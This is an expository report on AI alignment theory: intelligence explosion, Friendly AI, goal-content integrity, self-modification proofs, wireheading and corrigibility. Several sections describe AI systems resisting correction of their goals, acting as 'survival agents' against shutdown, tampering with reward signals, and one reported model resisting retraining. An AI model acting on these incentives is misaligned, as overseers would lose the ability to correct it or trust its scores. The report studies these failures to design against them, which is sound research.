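# Technical defences for the outcome of a Singularity started by an AI

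## The claim and the terms it uses

In this report, the Singularity is the period that begins when intelligence greater than human first exists, though writers have also used the word in other ways. It could begin with an artificial intelligence (AI) that keeps improving its own design past the human level. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute (a non-profit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI), examined this case in the book-length *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001). He argued that the AI would need to start with benevolent goals and keep them through every later change to it, despite hardware faults and its builders' mistakes. This report covers the technical defences that he and others have proposed to protect those goals.

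The idea of a machine that improves machines is older than the claim of 2001. Irving John Good, a mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime code-breaking, gave the standard argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. He welcomed the prospect and opened the paper by stating that human survival depends on building such a machine early. His condition, which the claim of 2001 is largely about, was that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

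The speed of the explosion would depend partly on two opposing effects. MIRI's *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* describes a feedback loop in which each gain in an AI's skill at designing AI makes the next gain easier. But Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) acknowledged in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* that the easiest improvements come first, so returns may diminish. They still expected rapid improvement, partly because they thought software was the bottleneck. If the software came late, there might already be enough spare hardware to run many copies of the AI at high speed.

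A takeoff is an AI's rise from about human level to far beyond it. A hard takeoff is one too fast for people to respond to. In 2001 Yudkowsky put the length of a hard takeoff at days or hours. In a later essay, *What I Think, If Not Why*, he measured time in the sequential steps of a two-gigahertz processor, which can perform about 10^15 in a week, 10^17 in two years and 10^19 in a century. He added that his argument would still hold if the takeoff lasted two years. Two years is a short time to notice that a powerful AI has gone wrong, agree on what to do and do it.

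Yudkowsky thought a hard takeoff was the most likely case. He also had an engineering reason to plan for one, since a design that works in a hard takeoff should also work in a slow one. A cautious revenue forecast for a toll bridge assumes half the expected traffic, while a cautious design for the bridge assumes ten times the expected traffic, most of it fifteen-ton trucks. A reader can accept this design rule while doubting that a hard takeoff is the most likely case, but much of the later dispute conflates the two.

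A seed AI is an AI designed to understand and rewrite itself, and so to improve its own ability to improve. Its successor is the next version, either a rewrite of the same AI or a new system that it builds. A goal, in this literature, is a state towards which a system steers the world. Yudkowsky's simplest example is a thermostat that turns on the heating at 72 degrees and the air conditioning at 74, and so steers a room towards 73. Saying that an AI "wants" something is shorthand for this kind of steering, though an AI steers by using a model of the world to predict the effects of actions.

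Friendly AI, with a capital F, is Yudkowsky's term for an AI whose actions benefit people and continue to do so as it improves itself. He meant "Friendly" to describe behaviour and did not assume that builders would copy human friendship instincts into a machine.

### The argument

As premises and a conclusion, the argument runs as follows. The wording is a reconstruction from several of Yudkowsky's texts.

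1. An AI that improves itself past the human level may become the strongest power in the world.
2. If it does, its goals largely decide what happens next.
3. Goals that were good at launch can go wrong later, and so can the result they produce.
4. Past some point, people may be unable to repair the failure.

Launching the AI with good goals is therefore not enough. The builders also need some assurance of integrity, which means that the outcome still follows from the intended values and not from an error, an attacker or a rival.

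The argument depends most on its first premise, which is also the least certain. Yudkowsky held that the first self-modifying AI beyond the human level would have, at least in potential, "nearly absolute physical power over our world", because it would develop nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules) as fast as physical processes allow, and nobody else would have comparable tools. He added that an entity could have unlimited power and never use it in a way that people would find obnoxious. But the premise depends on a forecast of a fast takeoff. If the takeoff lasted decades, and many states and companies kept pace, an AI with bad goals would be one dangerous actor among several, and the others might contain it. That would weaken the case for protection but not remove it. Even for a world with millions of diverse AIs, Yudkowsky advised designers to assume that a single hostile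 one could do humanity severe damage.

The second premise needs the word "largely" because, as Yudkowsky and colleagues conceded, nobody can guarantee the final outcome of an agent's dealings with its environment. Builders might be able to guarantee what the agent is trying to do. Their example was Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov. Inspecting the program could not establish that it would win, but might establish that it searched for winning positions and not for losing ones. A defence of the AI's goals therefore secures only part of what a good outcome requires, since accidents or opponents can still prevent one.

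The conclusion depends on the fourth premise, which is easy to overlook. If people could always switch off a faulty AI and start again, they could launch one, watch it and correct it, as they do with other software. In 2001 Yudkowsky assumed, as a precaution, that nobody would get the chance, so the first version to pass the human level would have to do so with no unrecoverable errors. It could have any number of errors that the AI or its builders could still fix, and most of the 2001 design is about keeping errors fixable.

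### Four routes to a corrupted outcome

The third premise covers several quite different failures, which this report divides into four routes for convenience. The division does not come from any of the works cited here, although each route appears in at least one of them.

**The AI changes its goals when it rewrites itself.** Yudkowsky and colleagues pointed out that a self-improving AI might have to make a million successive changes to its code without a single catastrophic effect. If each change independently carried a one-in-a-million chance of spoiling the goals, the chance of at least one failure would be about 63 per cent. To hold the total risk to 1 per cent, the risk per change would have to fall to about one in a hundred million.

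Value drift is an unintended change in goals over successive versions of an AI. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, Yudkowsky described how he expected it to happen by default. Researchers with shallow insight build an AI that improves itself haphazardly. Its changes make it more capable on balance, but some also shift its values. Eventually it becomes capable enough to make only changes with guaranteed effects, and its values then stay permanently as they are, including any drift so far. On this account, the danger is concentrated early, when the AI can alter itself but can't yet foresee the results.

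**The builders' errors carry forward.** In this case, the AI keeps exactly the goal it was given, but that goal was wrong. Yudkowsky called programmer error "nearly certain" and wanted designs that would survive even a basic philosophical mistake. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) gives two examples of what he feared. If people trained an AI to please its users by pressing a button to reward it, the AI might fill the solar system with ever larger stored numbers representing reward. An AI trained to make people smile might fill it with tiny smiling faces.

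An AI that reliably preserves its goals will preserve a mistaken goal just as reliably. It also has a reason to stop anyone from changing that goal, because the change would make things worse by the standard of the goal it has now. Any defence against drift therefore has to leave some way to correct a mistake in the original goal. Without one, humanity would wish for the rest of time that the programmers had done something differently, an outcome Yudkowsky called "Singularity Regret".

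**Stored goals can be damaged or tampered with.** An AI's goals are stored as patterns in physical memory, and radiation can flip a bit. A change made to one copy of a program may also fail to reach the others. Yudkowsky thought it fair to demand that Friendliness survive both problems, as well as a move to untrusted hardware spread across the Internet. He did not expect this to be very difficult once a self-modifying AI could write the code. He also treated it as a test, since goals too fragile to survive a few flipped bits would probably not survive a change in the AI's whole architecture. A person with access to the system could also flip bits deliberately and choose which ones to alter.

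**Another power overturns the result.** The outcome fails because a rival AI, a state or a company defeats the AI, even though the AI's goals may be good and undamaged. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard accused the Singularity Institute of neglecting the politics of this. His *SIAI critique* argued that the Singularity would completely change power relations in human society, and that very wealthy and powerful people and institutions would know this and try to manipulate the process in their own favour. He was criticising the institute's trust in the good intentions of leading researchers. His point also applies to outside pressure on laboratories, because people who can press a laboratory to change an AI's goals before launch don't need to fight the AI afterwards. Yudkowsky's most extreme answer to rivals, an AI that acts as the operating system for all matter in human space, raises different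 political objections.

### Two readings of "protection"

Protecting something usually means putting a barrier around it, so protecting an AI's goals suggests safeguards that its builders impose from outside, such as prohibitions, code that the AI cannot alter, or limits on what it may think about. The laws of robotics in Isaac Asimov's fiction are the popular model for such safeguards.

The Singularity Institute rejected this reading from the start. *What is Friendly AI?* (2001), its short introduction for general readers, says that a properly designed Friendly AI does not consist of, among other things, "protecting the goal system from modification". Stories about rebellious machines assume an innate nature that resists orders. A newly built AI has only the nature its builders give it, so there is no resistance to overcome by force. The builders' task is to make an AI that itself acts to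 keep its goals good, and they have already failed if it ever stops doing so.

*Creating Friendly AI* contains the technical argument behind this. A feature of a self-modifying AI survives repeated rewriting only if the AI's description of itself includes the feature and its goals give a reason to keep it. Yudkowsky compared two interventions. If programmers add code that makes the AI believe the sky is green and ignore all contrary evidence, a young AI will believe it, but an AI that can examine its own beliefs will find the anomaly and remove it. If they replace a fast sorting routine with a slow one, the AI will restore the fast one, or reinvent it if they have erased every trace, because its goals call for speed. A ban imposed from outside resembles the implanted belief about the sky. Programmers who rely on one soon need a second ban to protect the first and a third to protect the second,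 and every gain in the AI's intelligence threatens the whole structure.

Safeguards are still possible, but the AI has to agree to them, and Yudkowsky thought that it would. A young Friendly AI would presumably recommend restrictions for another AI that was just as new and untested. People tend to exempt themselves from such judgements, a bias he attributed to evolution. An AI has not undergone evolution, so it should lack this bias and recommend the same restrictions for itself. A safeguard that slightly hampers a sound AI and greatly hampers a faulty one then serves the AI's own goals, as long as the AI assigns a significant probability to being faulty.

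This argument assumes an AI that can read and rewrite its entire design, and Yudkowsky applied it only to mature systems. He allowed builders to support a young AI with features that it could not yet justify for itself. If a system cannot freely rewrite itself, outside constraints are more useful than the green-sky example suggests. The argument also offers no remedy for an AI whose goals are already bad, since such an AI has no motive to consent to anything. The two readings hardly conflict when the threat is radiation or a thief, because a Friendly AI would also want protection against them.

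### From 2001 to late 2026

The institute's emphasis shifted over its first decade. *Creating Friendly AI* was mainly about recovering from error, through a goal architecture that treats the AI's current goals as open to correction. In the 2004 essay Yudkowsky divided the problem into three tasks: keeping a well-specified target constant in a goal system that modifies itself, choosing something good to do with the AI, and finding a kind of target that does not wipe out humanity as a side effect. He thought the third was the hard part and the first was relatively straightforward in theory, a judgement that his institute's later work on proof put in doubt. For the target, he proposed that the AI work out what humanity would wish for if people knew more and thought faster, and let that wish rewrite the AI's own rules. By 2010 Yudkowsky and colleagues summarised Friendly AI as AI with benevolent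 motivations "reliably stable under self-improvement". They did not mean fixed moral opinions, and noted that an AI programmed with the explicit values of 1800 might now be fighting to re-establish slavery.

When this work began, there was no AI for it to apply to. The institute wrote in 2001 that every existing AI was a tool, and it admitted that its hope of true AI within ten years was not a cautious estimate. The question is less hypothetical in late 2026. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude language models, says that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code merged into the company's codebases in May 2026, and several laboratories now track how much of their AI research AI systems carry out. Anthropic's figure is self-reported, and writing code is only part of building an AI. The company's staff still review the code, and it reports that review has become the new bottleneck.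 No laboratory has publicly shown a fully autonomous loop, in which an AI designs and trains its successors without any human work. The process also differs from the one Yudkowsky pictured, in which a program edits its own source code and understands what it edits. Present-day language models help people train new models. A new model's goals come from its training, so they can differ from its predecessor's even if no person or AI decided to change them.

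## Whether a self-modifying AI would keep its own goals

An AI that can rewrite its own code could also rewrite its goals. Several researchers have argued that it would normally choose not to, which would give builders a defence against value drift that they did not have to design. Goal stability means that an agent able to change its goals neither chooses to nor does so by accident. The best-known argument is mainly about choice, so the two cases need separate treatment.

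### Omohundro's argument

The standard argument that a self-modifying AI would keep its own goals comes from the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), he argued that sufficiently advanced AIs of almost any design would develop certain "drives", meaning tendencies that are present unless designers explicitly counteract them. One of these is a tendency to protect their goals from modification. His reasoning is easy to follow in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a short conference talk.

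He defined an intelligent system minimally, as one that tries to accomplish a goal by taking the actions most likely to accomplish it, whether engineers built it from neural networks or theorem provers. Some of those actions change the system's own software or hardware, and these have unusually large consequences because they affect everything it does afterwards. A faster algorithm would help it pursue its present goal for as long as it runs, but a change that slightly shifted the goal would harm that pursuit for just as long. The system therefore has a reason to study itself before changing anything. It also has a reason to state its goals explicitly, so that later versions make changes that serve the goals it has now.

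Omohundro expected the explicit statement to take the form of a utility function, a rule that gives every possible outcome a number for how desirable it is. An agent with a utility function picks the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average utility of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. He reasoned that agents that don't choose this way can lose resources for nothing. For example, someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will travel in circles and pay for every trip. A self-improving AI would look for such flaws in its own design and remove them if the repair didn't take too many resources.

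When a self-modifying AI considers replacing its utility function, it evaluates the replacement with its current one. A future version with a different function would steer towards different outcomes, so the replacement normally scores worse. Omohundro's usual example was a robot whose only goal is to win chess games. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) says the robot would resist an attempt to make it play checkers as well, even though checkers is harmless, because it would then play less chess.

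In *The Superintelligent Will*, Nick Bostrom (2012) called the same tendency "goal-content integrity". His version does not need a utility function. An agent is more likely to achieve its present final goals if it still has them later, so it has a reason now to prevent changes to them. The argument covers only final goals, which the agent pursues for their own sake. An intelligent agent will routinely drop or replace subgoals as it learns. Bostrom considered goal-content integrity even more fundamental than survival for software agents, because a program that can copy itself may lose nothing when one copy is deleted if the other copies pursue the same goal.

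He was more cautious than Omohundro about how coherent such agents would become. An agent with slightly incoherent beliefs can be exploited only if someone is around to do it. If it expects nobody to try, it may reasonably decide that removing every inconsistency isn't worth the effort. Omohundro's argument that an advanced AI would become an agent with a clean utility function is therefore weaker than his argument that an agent with a utility function would protect it.

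Recent critics have questioned both steps. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) discusses the parallel argument about self-preservation. Even if survival helps an agent with one of its goals, it may not help with the whole set. The argument for goal preservation has the same gap. An AI that wants to grow trees and also wants its owners to have the last word might prefer a change that its owners ordered. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) objects to the assumption of a single overriding goal. Language models learn from texts that express many different human values, which on this view no single utility function could capture. These objections are good reasons not to predict a particular system's behaviour from the general argument. Neither affects the central observation that an agent can evaluate a change of goals only by its present goals.

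Language models have shown some resistance to having their values changed. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model that expected retraining behaved during training in a way that would limit the change, though the training still had some effect.

### When changing the goal serves the goal

Omohundro and Bostrom both allowed exceptions, and the most important involve other agents. In Omohundro's examples, an impoverished AI might accept payment for adding a marketer's products to its goals. A defeated military system would accept changes that preserved some of its original goals if the alternative was destruction, and a criminal one might agree to "rehabilitation" to avoid confinement. In Bostrom's example, potential partners may refuse a deal with an agent that could break its word, so the agent might make keeping its past commitments a final goal and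 let them verify the change. Omohundro credited a related case to the researcher Carl Shulman, in which an agent could add to its utility function a desire for revenge even when this would harm the agent itself, then show the change to its opponents to deter them.

Another exception arises when part of a utility function takes up a lot of memory and will probably never affect a decision, because the agent gains by deleting it. A forest-tending AI might delete the part about a tree species it believes is extinct. If the species turned up again, the AI would no longer have any reason to care for it.

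An agent can also have goals about its own goals. Omohundro gave a deliberately odd example, a function that rewards the time during which the agent's stored utility function has the value zero. The agent would best satisfy this goal by overwriting its stored function. Omohundro thought nobody would want to build such a system. Bostrom gave a more ordinary case, an agent whose final goal is to become the kind of agent that is motivated by compassion. People are more like this agent than like the chess robot. Someone who decides to have a child, for example, may not yet value the child for its own sake but expect to later.

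In each of these cases, the AI judges by its present goals that it should change them. The bargaining cases matter most for protecting a good outcome, because an AI with good goals might give up part of them to avoid destruction. A rival able to make a credible threat could therefore alter those goals without gaining access to the AI's code.

### Three ways to value a new utility function

Omohundro's paper contained no theorem or experiment on this point. *AI prediction case study 5* later assessed the paper as a forecast and classified Omohundro's methods as philosophical argument and expert judgement. Everitt, Filan and colleagues put the argument into mathematical form in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) and looked for situations where it fails.

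The model divides time into steps. At each step, the agent takes an action in the world and chooses any utility function for the next step. Real systems would have less freedom, but a guarantee that holds for an agent with unlimited freedom also holds for one with less. The utility of a single step lies between 0 and 1. The agent multiplies utility that lies k steps ahead by γ^k, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1, so the distant future counts for less.

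To choose what to do, the agent needs a value function, a formula for the total discounted utility it expects from a course of action. Everitt and colleagues compared three value functions. They differ in which utility function scores the future and in whether the agent accounts for how a modification will change its later behaviour.

Suppose an AI has the goal of growing trees and gets one chance to replace it with the goal of collecting stones. If it keeps the tree goal, the result will be 90 trees and no stones. If it switches, the result will be 10 trees and a million stones. To put both goals on a utility scale from 0 to 1, the tree function divides the number of trees by 100, and the stone function divides the number of stones by a million. The AI considers only the final result.

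A hedonistic value function scores each future moment with whatever utility function the agent will have at that moment. If the AI keeps its goal, the tree function will score the result at 0.9. If it switches, the stone function will score the result at 1.0. The AI therefore switches, and ending up with 10 trees doesn't lower its score because the stone function doesn't count trees.

An ignorant value function scores the future with the present utility function but ignores how the modification would affect later actions. The AI expects to go on growing trees whichever utility function it installs, so it predicts 90 trees either way, scores both options at 0.9 and has no preference between them. If it happens to switch, it will get 10 trees. The definition of goal stability also has to exclude this accidental failure.

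An AI with a realistic value function scores the future with its present utility function and correctly predicts that a stone-collecting successor will collect stones. The present function counts trees, so the successor's million stones add nothing to the score. Keeping the goal scores 0.9 and switching scores 0.1, so the AI keeps its goal.

| Value function | Score for keeping the tree goal | Score for switching to stones | Choice |
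|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 0.9 | 1.0 | Switches |
| Ignorant | 0.9 | 0.9 (wrongly expects 90 trees) | No preference |
| Realistic | 0.9 | 0.1 | Keeps |

The hedonistic result depends on the scale. If the stone function scored stones out of two million, switching would score only 0.5 and the AI would keep its tree function. But Everitt and colleagues proved that a hedonistic agent free to choose any utility function can always get the maximum score by installing one that gives every outcome a 1. They described a chess program that submits its moves as text and discovers a bug that lets it submit a command to install such a function. The program then gets a perfect score whether or not it plays chess. It might be indifferent to what happens next, including being shut down. In the worst case it becomes what they called a survival agent, which acts only to stay in operation and to stop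 anyone from restoring the old function.

They proved that if a realistic agent's initial policy (its rule for choosing actions) is optimal by the realistic value function, every policy it later adopts will also act optimally by the original utility function. The proof is by contradiction. If a successor would act worse than the original policy in some situation that might arise, adopting it would lower expected utility, because that situation has a probability above zero. An agent that always takes the best option would therefore not adopt it. The same reasoning applies to the successor's own choice of successor, and so on.

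The theorem permits harmless modifications, such as speeding up the code without changing the agent's decisions. Bill Hibbard had already shown that at least one optimal policy never modifies itself. Everitt and colleagues showed that all optimal policies make only harmless modifications, which is more useful to a builder who can't control which one the agent ends up with. Their result also means that builders do not need to add a penalty for self-modification to the goal. A penalty could block useful improvements, and Omohundro expected a capable AI to get round one anyway, for example by building a second machine to run the modified code.

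Intelligence alone therefore does not make an agent's goals stable. The agent must also be designed to score the future by its present goals, and it must foresee what its modifications will do. Everitt and colleagues warned that reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to obtain reward, can create the hedonistic incentive. Foresight is also difficult when the successor is more capable than the agent judging it, which is one reason researchers later became interested in proofs about successors.

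### Small errors can grow

The theorem also assumes that the agent optimises perfectly. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, kept the model and relaxed this assumption. They considered an agent that may choose a slightly worse option than the best one, so long as the loss in expected discounted utility is no more than a small amount, ε. If such an agent cannot modify itself, its choices stay within ε of the best. If it can, the worst-case loss measured from step t onwards is

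min(ε/γ^(t−1), 1/(1−γ)).

The formula follows from discounting. Suppose that at the first step the agent considers a successor that will behave well until step t and then lose δ utility. The agent discounts that loss to γ^(t−1) × δ. It may accept any discounted loss below ε, so δ can be as large as ε/γ^(t−1). The other term, 1/(1−γ), is the most utility any agent can obtain, and so the most it can lose.

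With γ = 0.9, an agent can obtain at most 10. If ε is 0.01, a thousandth of that, the worst-case loss starts at 0.01 and reaches about 0.1 at step 23, about 1 at step 45 and the full 10 at step 67. The agent may then achieve nothing that its original goal values, although the decision that led there looked almost perfect when the agent made it. A more patient agent deteriorates more slowly. With γ = 0.99 and an error of the same proportion, the worst-case loss becomes total at around step 690.

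Self-modification is dangerous for an agent that chooses carelessly, even if it knows exactly what it wants, but it does not amplify errors in the agent's knowledge. Tětek and colleagues examined perfect optimisers with a slightly wrong utility function, a slightly wrong model of the world or the wrong discount factor. These agents do worse than they should, but self-modification does not make them worse over time, because they never accept a change they judge harmful. If the utility function is wrong by up to 0.01 at each step and γ is 0.9, the loss is at most 0.2 out of 10, both at the start and a thousand steps later. An error of the same size in the agent's predictions can cause a loss of up to about 1.65, which is serious but also does not grow.

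How worrying this is depends on why the agent discounts the future. If people really do care less about the distant future, the agent has lost only ε by their standard, and there is no problem. But if the builders added the discount factor only to make the calculation manageable, the agent has sacrificed something they wanted to keep. Tětek and colleagues also described a worst case, assuming unlimited self-modification and no way for people to correct the agent. They did not claim that a typical agent would deteriorate this fast, and they left open the possibility that an agent that knew about its own errors would be more reluctant to modify itself.

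Even so, the result removes the guarantee for any real agent, since none optimises perfectly. It also gives some support to Yudkowsky's expectation that drift would happen early, while an AI can alter itself but can't yet judge the changes well. Existing systems differ greatly from both models, but *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that even well-meant updates can weaken their safety.

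### Wireheading

An agent can also keep its formal goal and still defeat the purpose behind it. In wireheading, for example, an agent alters its own measure of success. The name refers to rats that had wires in the pleasure centres of their brains and ignored food and sex to keep pressing the button that stimulated them.

Omohundro applied the idea to his chess robot. A register in the robot's memory records how many games it has won. If the utility function rewards a large number in that register, the robot can raise its score much faster by writing in a larger number than by winning games. It would then have no reason to play chess, even though its utility function would be unchanged and it would resist anyone who tried to change it.

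Everitt and colleagues use the word more narrowly, for an agent that corrupts the evidence or reward reaching it from outside. They treat replacing a utility function as a separate failure, the hedonistic self-modification described above. The distinction matters because their theorem protects only the utility function. A realistic chess agent would refuse to install a function that always returns 1. But if its original function rewards the win signals it receives, it might still tamper with the chessboard program to make it always report a win. Similarly, a tree-growing AI that scores itself by the number of trees its camera reports could show the camera a picture of 100 trees. The picture would score 1.0, compared with 0.9 for growing 90 real trees.

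Omohundro proposed defining utility by what people want to happen in the world, so that the robot values winning chess games rather than the number in the register. This removes the incentive to falsify the number, because doing so would add no utility. But an AI learns about the world only through its inputs, so the builders have to make the function refer to trees and chess games themselves, as the AI's model represents them. This is much harder than writing down a number to maximise.

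Opinions differ on how dangerous a wireheading AI would be. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* suggests that such a reward-driven agent may never become superintelligent, because it does not model itself and so cannot protect or improve its own hardware. This argument does not apply to an agent that does model itself. If that agent's score depends on a register, it has good reason to guard the register against people who might reset it.

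### The same incentive protects bad goals

An AI that reliably keeps its goals will keep a mistaken goal as firmly as a good one. Everitt and colleagues therefore listed resistance to modification as the main risk of realistic agents, the only kind in their comparison that reliably keeps its goals.

In the tree example, a small mistake in the function is enough to make the AI reject a correction. Suppose the builders wanted living trees but wrote a function that counts every standing trunk, dead or alive. Under that function the AI will produce 90 trunks, most of them dead. The builders notice and offer a corrected function, which would lead to 60 living trees and no dead ones. A realistic AI scores the correction with the function it already has, which gives 0.9 for the 90 trunks and 0.6 for the 60 living trees. It rejects the correction even if it fully understands what the builders meant,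 because their intention is not part of the score.

Planning for the goal to change does not by itself solve the problem. In value learning, an AI begins with a provisional utility function and revises it as it learns what people want. Everitt and colleagues pointed out that a realistic agent may judge the planned revisions by the provisional function, find that they reduce its score, and modify itself so that it no longer learns. It could also switch off the exploratory actions that would have revealed errors in its model of the world, since exploration usually reduces utility in the short run.

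An ignorant agent is indifferent to what happens to its utility function, so it would not resist correction or damage. As an AI gets better at predicting the effects of self-modification, it becomes harder to corrupt by accident, but also harder for its builders to correct. Builders who want to prevent accidental corruption and still be able to correct the AI need a goal that itself gives the AI a reason to accept correction, a property known as corrigibility.

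## Goals built to be corrected

In 2001 Yudkowsky used a story to illustrate the danger of an AI protecting a mistaken goal. A programmer tells his AI to love its "mommy and daddy", and the AI takes this to mean that it should turn the universe into copies of him. He protests that he meant something else and asks to revise the goal. The AI refuses, because a revised AI would make fewer copies.

An order to accept correction is itself a goal, so the programmers can word it badly, and the AI will then protect the bad wording as firmly as it protected the original mistake. In the story, the obvious patch is to add a higher goal of having whatever goals the programmer wants. The AI then concludes that the programmer's satisfaction with its goals is what really matters, and plans to rewire his brain so that he will be satisfied with anything.

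*Creating Friendly AI* instead proposes an AI that thinks its written goal may be wrong. Such an AI has its own reason to listen to the people who wrote the goal, because it can learn from them. Most of the book's architecture extends this idea to increasingly deep mistakes.

### Why mistaken subgoals disappear

The architecture starts from what Yudkowsky called a cleanly causal goal system, which contains only supergoals, beliefs and decisions. The supergoal is the top goal, which gives all others their value, and in a Friendly AI the only supergoal is Friendliness. A subgoal is just a belief that some action or event will lead to the supergoal. That action or event is desirable only to the extent that the AI expects it to help.

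Suppose an AI with a camera and a microphone has the goal of causing a loud noise, which it values at 100. During a thunderstorm it notices that noises follow flashes of light. It can make a flash with its monitor, which it values at minus 1. It is 80 per cent confident that flashes cause noises, and thinks that if they do, a flash will work 95 per cent of the time. The expected value of the noise is therefore about 76, so the AI flashes the monitor. It hears nothing. By Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities given new evidence, its confidence falls from 80 per cent to about 17. Another flash is still worth trying, but a second failure cuts its confidence to about 1 per cent, which is too low to justify a third, and the AI stops.

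The mistaken subgoal was only a prediction, so it lost its value when the prediction failed, and nobody had to delete it. This is why Yudkowsky warned programmers never to promote one of their own subgoals to a supergoal. For example, they may want a young AI to concentrate on improving itself because a more capable Friendly AI could do more good later. If they give the AI this reason, it will stop improving itself when doing so no longer helps, whereas it would continue if they had made self-improvement a separate supergoal.

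The supergoal itself has no such protection, because the AI uses its current supergoal to judge any change to it. Yudkowsky then made supergoals open to evidence too.

### The written goal as a hypothesis

Under external reference semantics, an AI aims at a target outside itself, actual Friendliness, and treats its written goal as a hypothesis about that target. If the written description is 90 per cent likely to be right and a plan is 90 per cent likely to meet it, the plan has only an 81 per cent chance of being Friendly, counting only the cases where the description is right. Yudkowsky compared this with two worse ways to store a goal. An AI that aims at "whatever my concept of Friendliness contains" can succeed by replacing the contents with something easier, which is a form of wireheading. An AI that aims at the particular description its programmers wrote avoids this problem but will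 reject their improvements to it.

The programmers' statements then become evidence. The AI that grows trees can show how this works. Its builders may want living trees, or they may want standing trunks whether dead or alive, and the AI gives each hypothesis a probability of 0.5. It tells the builders that it intends to let some trees die, and they object. It thinks they would object with probability 0.9 if they wanted living trees and 0.1 if they wanted trunks, so the objection is nine times likelier under the first hypothesis. Bayes' theorem gives the new probability that they want living trees:

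(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.45 / 0.50 = 0.9.

The update can change what the AI does. Suppose one plan would produce 90 trunks, 40 of them alive, and another would produce 60 living trees and no dead ones. To score each plan, the AI divides its number of living trees and its number of trunks by 100, weights each result by the probability that the builders want that quantity maximised, and adds the two.

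| What the AI has heard | Probability that the builders want living trees | Score for 90 trunks | Score for 60 living trees | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 90 trunks |
| An objection | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 60 living trees |
| No objection when asked | 0.1 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 90 trunks |

The AI also has a reason to ask before it acts. It expects an objection half the time, so its expected score is 0.725 if it asks (the average of 0.60 and 0.85) and 0.65 if it acts without asking. An AI with a fixed goal of counting trunks would see no benefit in asking.

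Asking early matters because an AI that is willing to accept correction can still do great harm before it asks. In a later version of Yudkowsky's story, the AI agrees to revise its goal, but it has already transformed the American Midwest during the conversation. In the final version, it has learned that a ten-second delay matters little compared with destroying the Midwest by mistake, so it asks before acting.

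How much a statement from the programmers changes the AI's estimate depends mainly on how unlikely they would be to make it if it were false. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, the AI assigns a 90 per cent probability to an action being Friendly, and only about a one in 10,000 chance that the programmers will call it unFriendly if it is Friendly. If they do call it unFriendly, the AI assigns a 99.9 per cent probability to their being right.

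This gives the programmers a lot of influence, which they can lose by exaggerating. If they label statements 99 per cent certain and a fifth turn out to be false, the AI will learn to read "99 per cent" as 80. A deliberate lie is worse, because it casts doubt on everything else they have told the AI, including that they can be trusted. The AI trusts its programmers partly because they say they are trustworthy. Yudkowsky admitted that this is circular, but pointed out that the AI can test their reliability on other questions. If it has an independent reason to distrust them, their reassurances will not remove it.

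He also warned that attaching probabilities to goals is not enough. A system's numbers might be called probabilities but work only as weights that rise or fall when certain signals arrive. Its real goal is then likely to become getting those signals, and it will have a reason to produce them itself. The AI has to treat what the programmers say as evidence about a fact that stays the same whatever they say.

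### Learning why the programmers judge as they do

An AI that learns only its programmers' individual moral judgements depends on them for every new case and inherits their errors. Yudkowsky therefore wanted the AI to learn what caused those judgements, and he called these causes shapers. A belief that all people count equally is a shaper, and so is the more basic tendency to demand a reason before treating two people differently. Shapers can also support or discredit one another. For example, most people would discount one of their moral beliefs if they discovered it came from a factual mistake.

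He imagined an AI that controls a city's traffic. Its programmers tell it, one vehicle at a time, to get each vehicle to its destination at 40 miles per hour. After thousands of such instructions, the AI will probably expect the same for vehicle 4,145. If a programmer then says 39, with almost no confidence, the AI may reasonably go on thinking that 40 is right, because it has inferred a general rule behind the instructions and can use that rule to question one of them.

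The same method lets the AI correct a moral judgement without discarding what was sound in it. Suppose a programmer calls an action right because of a principle the AI accepts and a false belief about the facts. The AI can keep the principle, correct the belief and work out what the programmer would have said without the mistake.

People often cannot fully explain their judgements, so Yudkowsky added anchors, which mark judgements whose causes the AI does not yet know completely. If a programmer says that an action is wrong but she isn't sure why, the AI should assume that there may be a good reason and look for it. If she gives a reason that turns out to be wrong, the AI will still suspect that she had a better one, so a bad argument does not discredit a sound judgement.

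Anchors and shapers together are meant to make the result independent of who wrote the code. The AI would trace its programmers' judgements back to mental features that nearly all people share, and use those in place of one programmer's personality. This requires a capable AI, and Yudkowsky thought a young AI's guesses about shapers might be totally useless, perhaps even when a hard takeoff first became possible. In 2004 he replaced this account of the AI's target with Coherent Extrapolated Volition.

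### Treating the design as a possible mistake

The AI's architecture could also be wrong, including the part that tells it to look for shapers. Yudkowsky uses the name "causal validity semantics" for a design in which the AI treats its whole construction as the result of what its makers were trying to do. The AI then treats a line of code only as evidence that a programmer thought it was a good idea. Writing a craving for ice cream into the source code would work only if typing "I think you should have a craving for ice cream" to the AI would also have worked.

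He compares correcting a design error to correcting a typing error. An AI that sets out to type "friendly" and finds "frq" on the screen will delete the q and restore what it would have typed without the interference, unless it has some reason to think the new word is better. In the same way, an AI could compare its design with what its makers were trying to achieve and fix any discrepancy, whether the cause was a flipped bit, a buggy line or a misguided theory. If the programmers decided that causal validity semantics had itself been a mistake, the AI should ideally agree and remove it.

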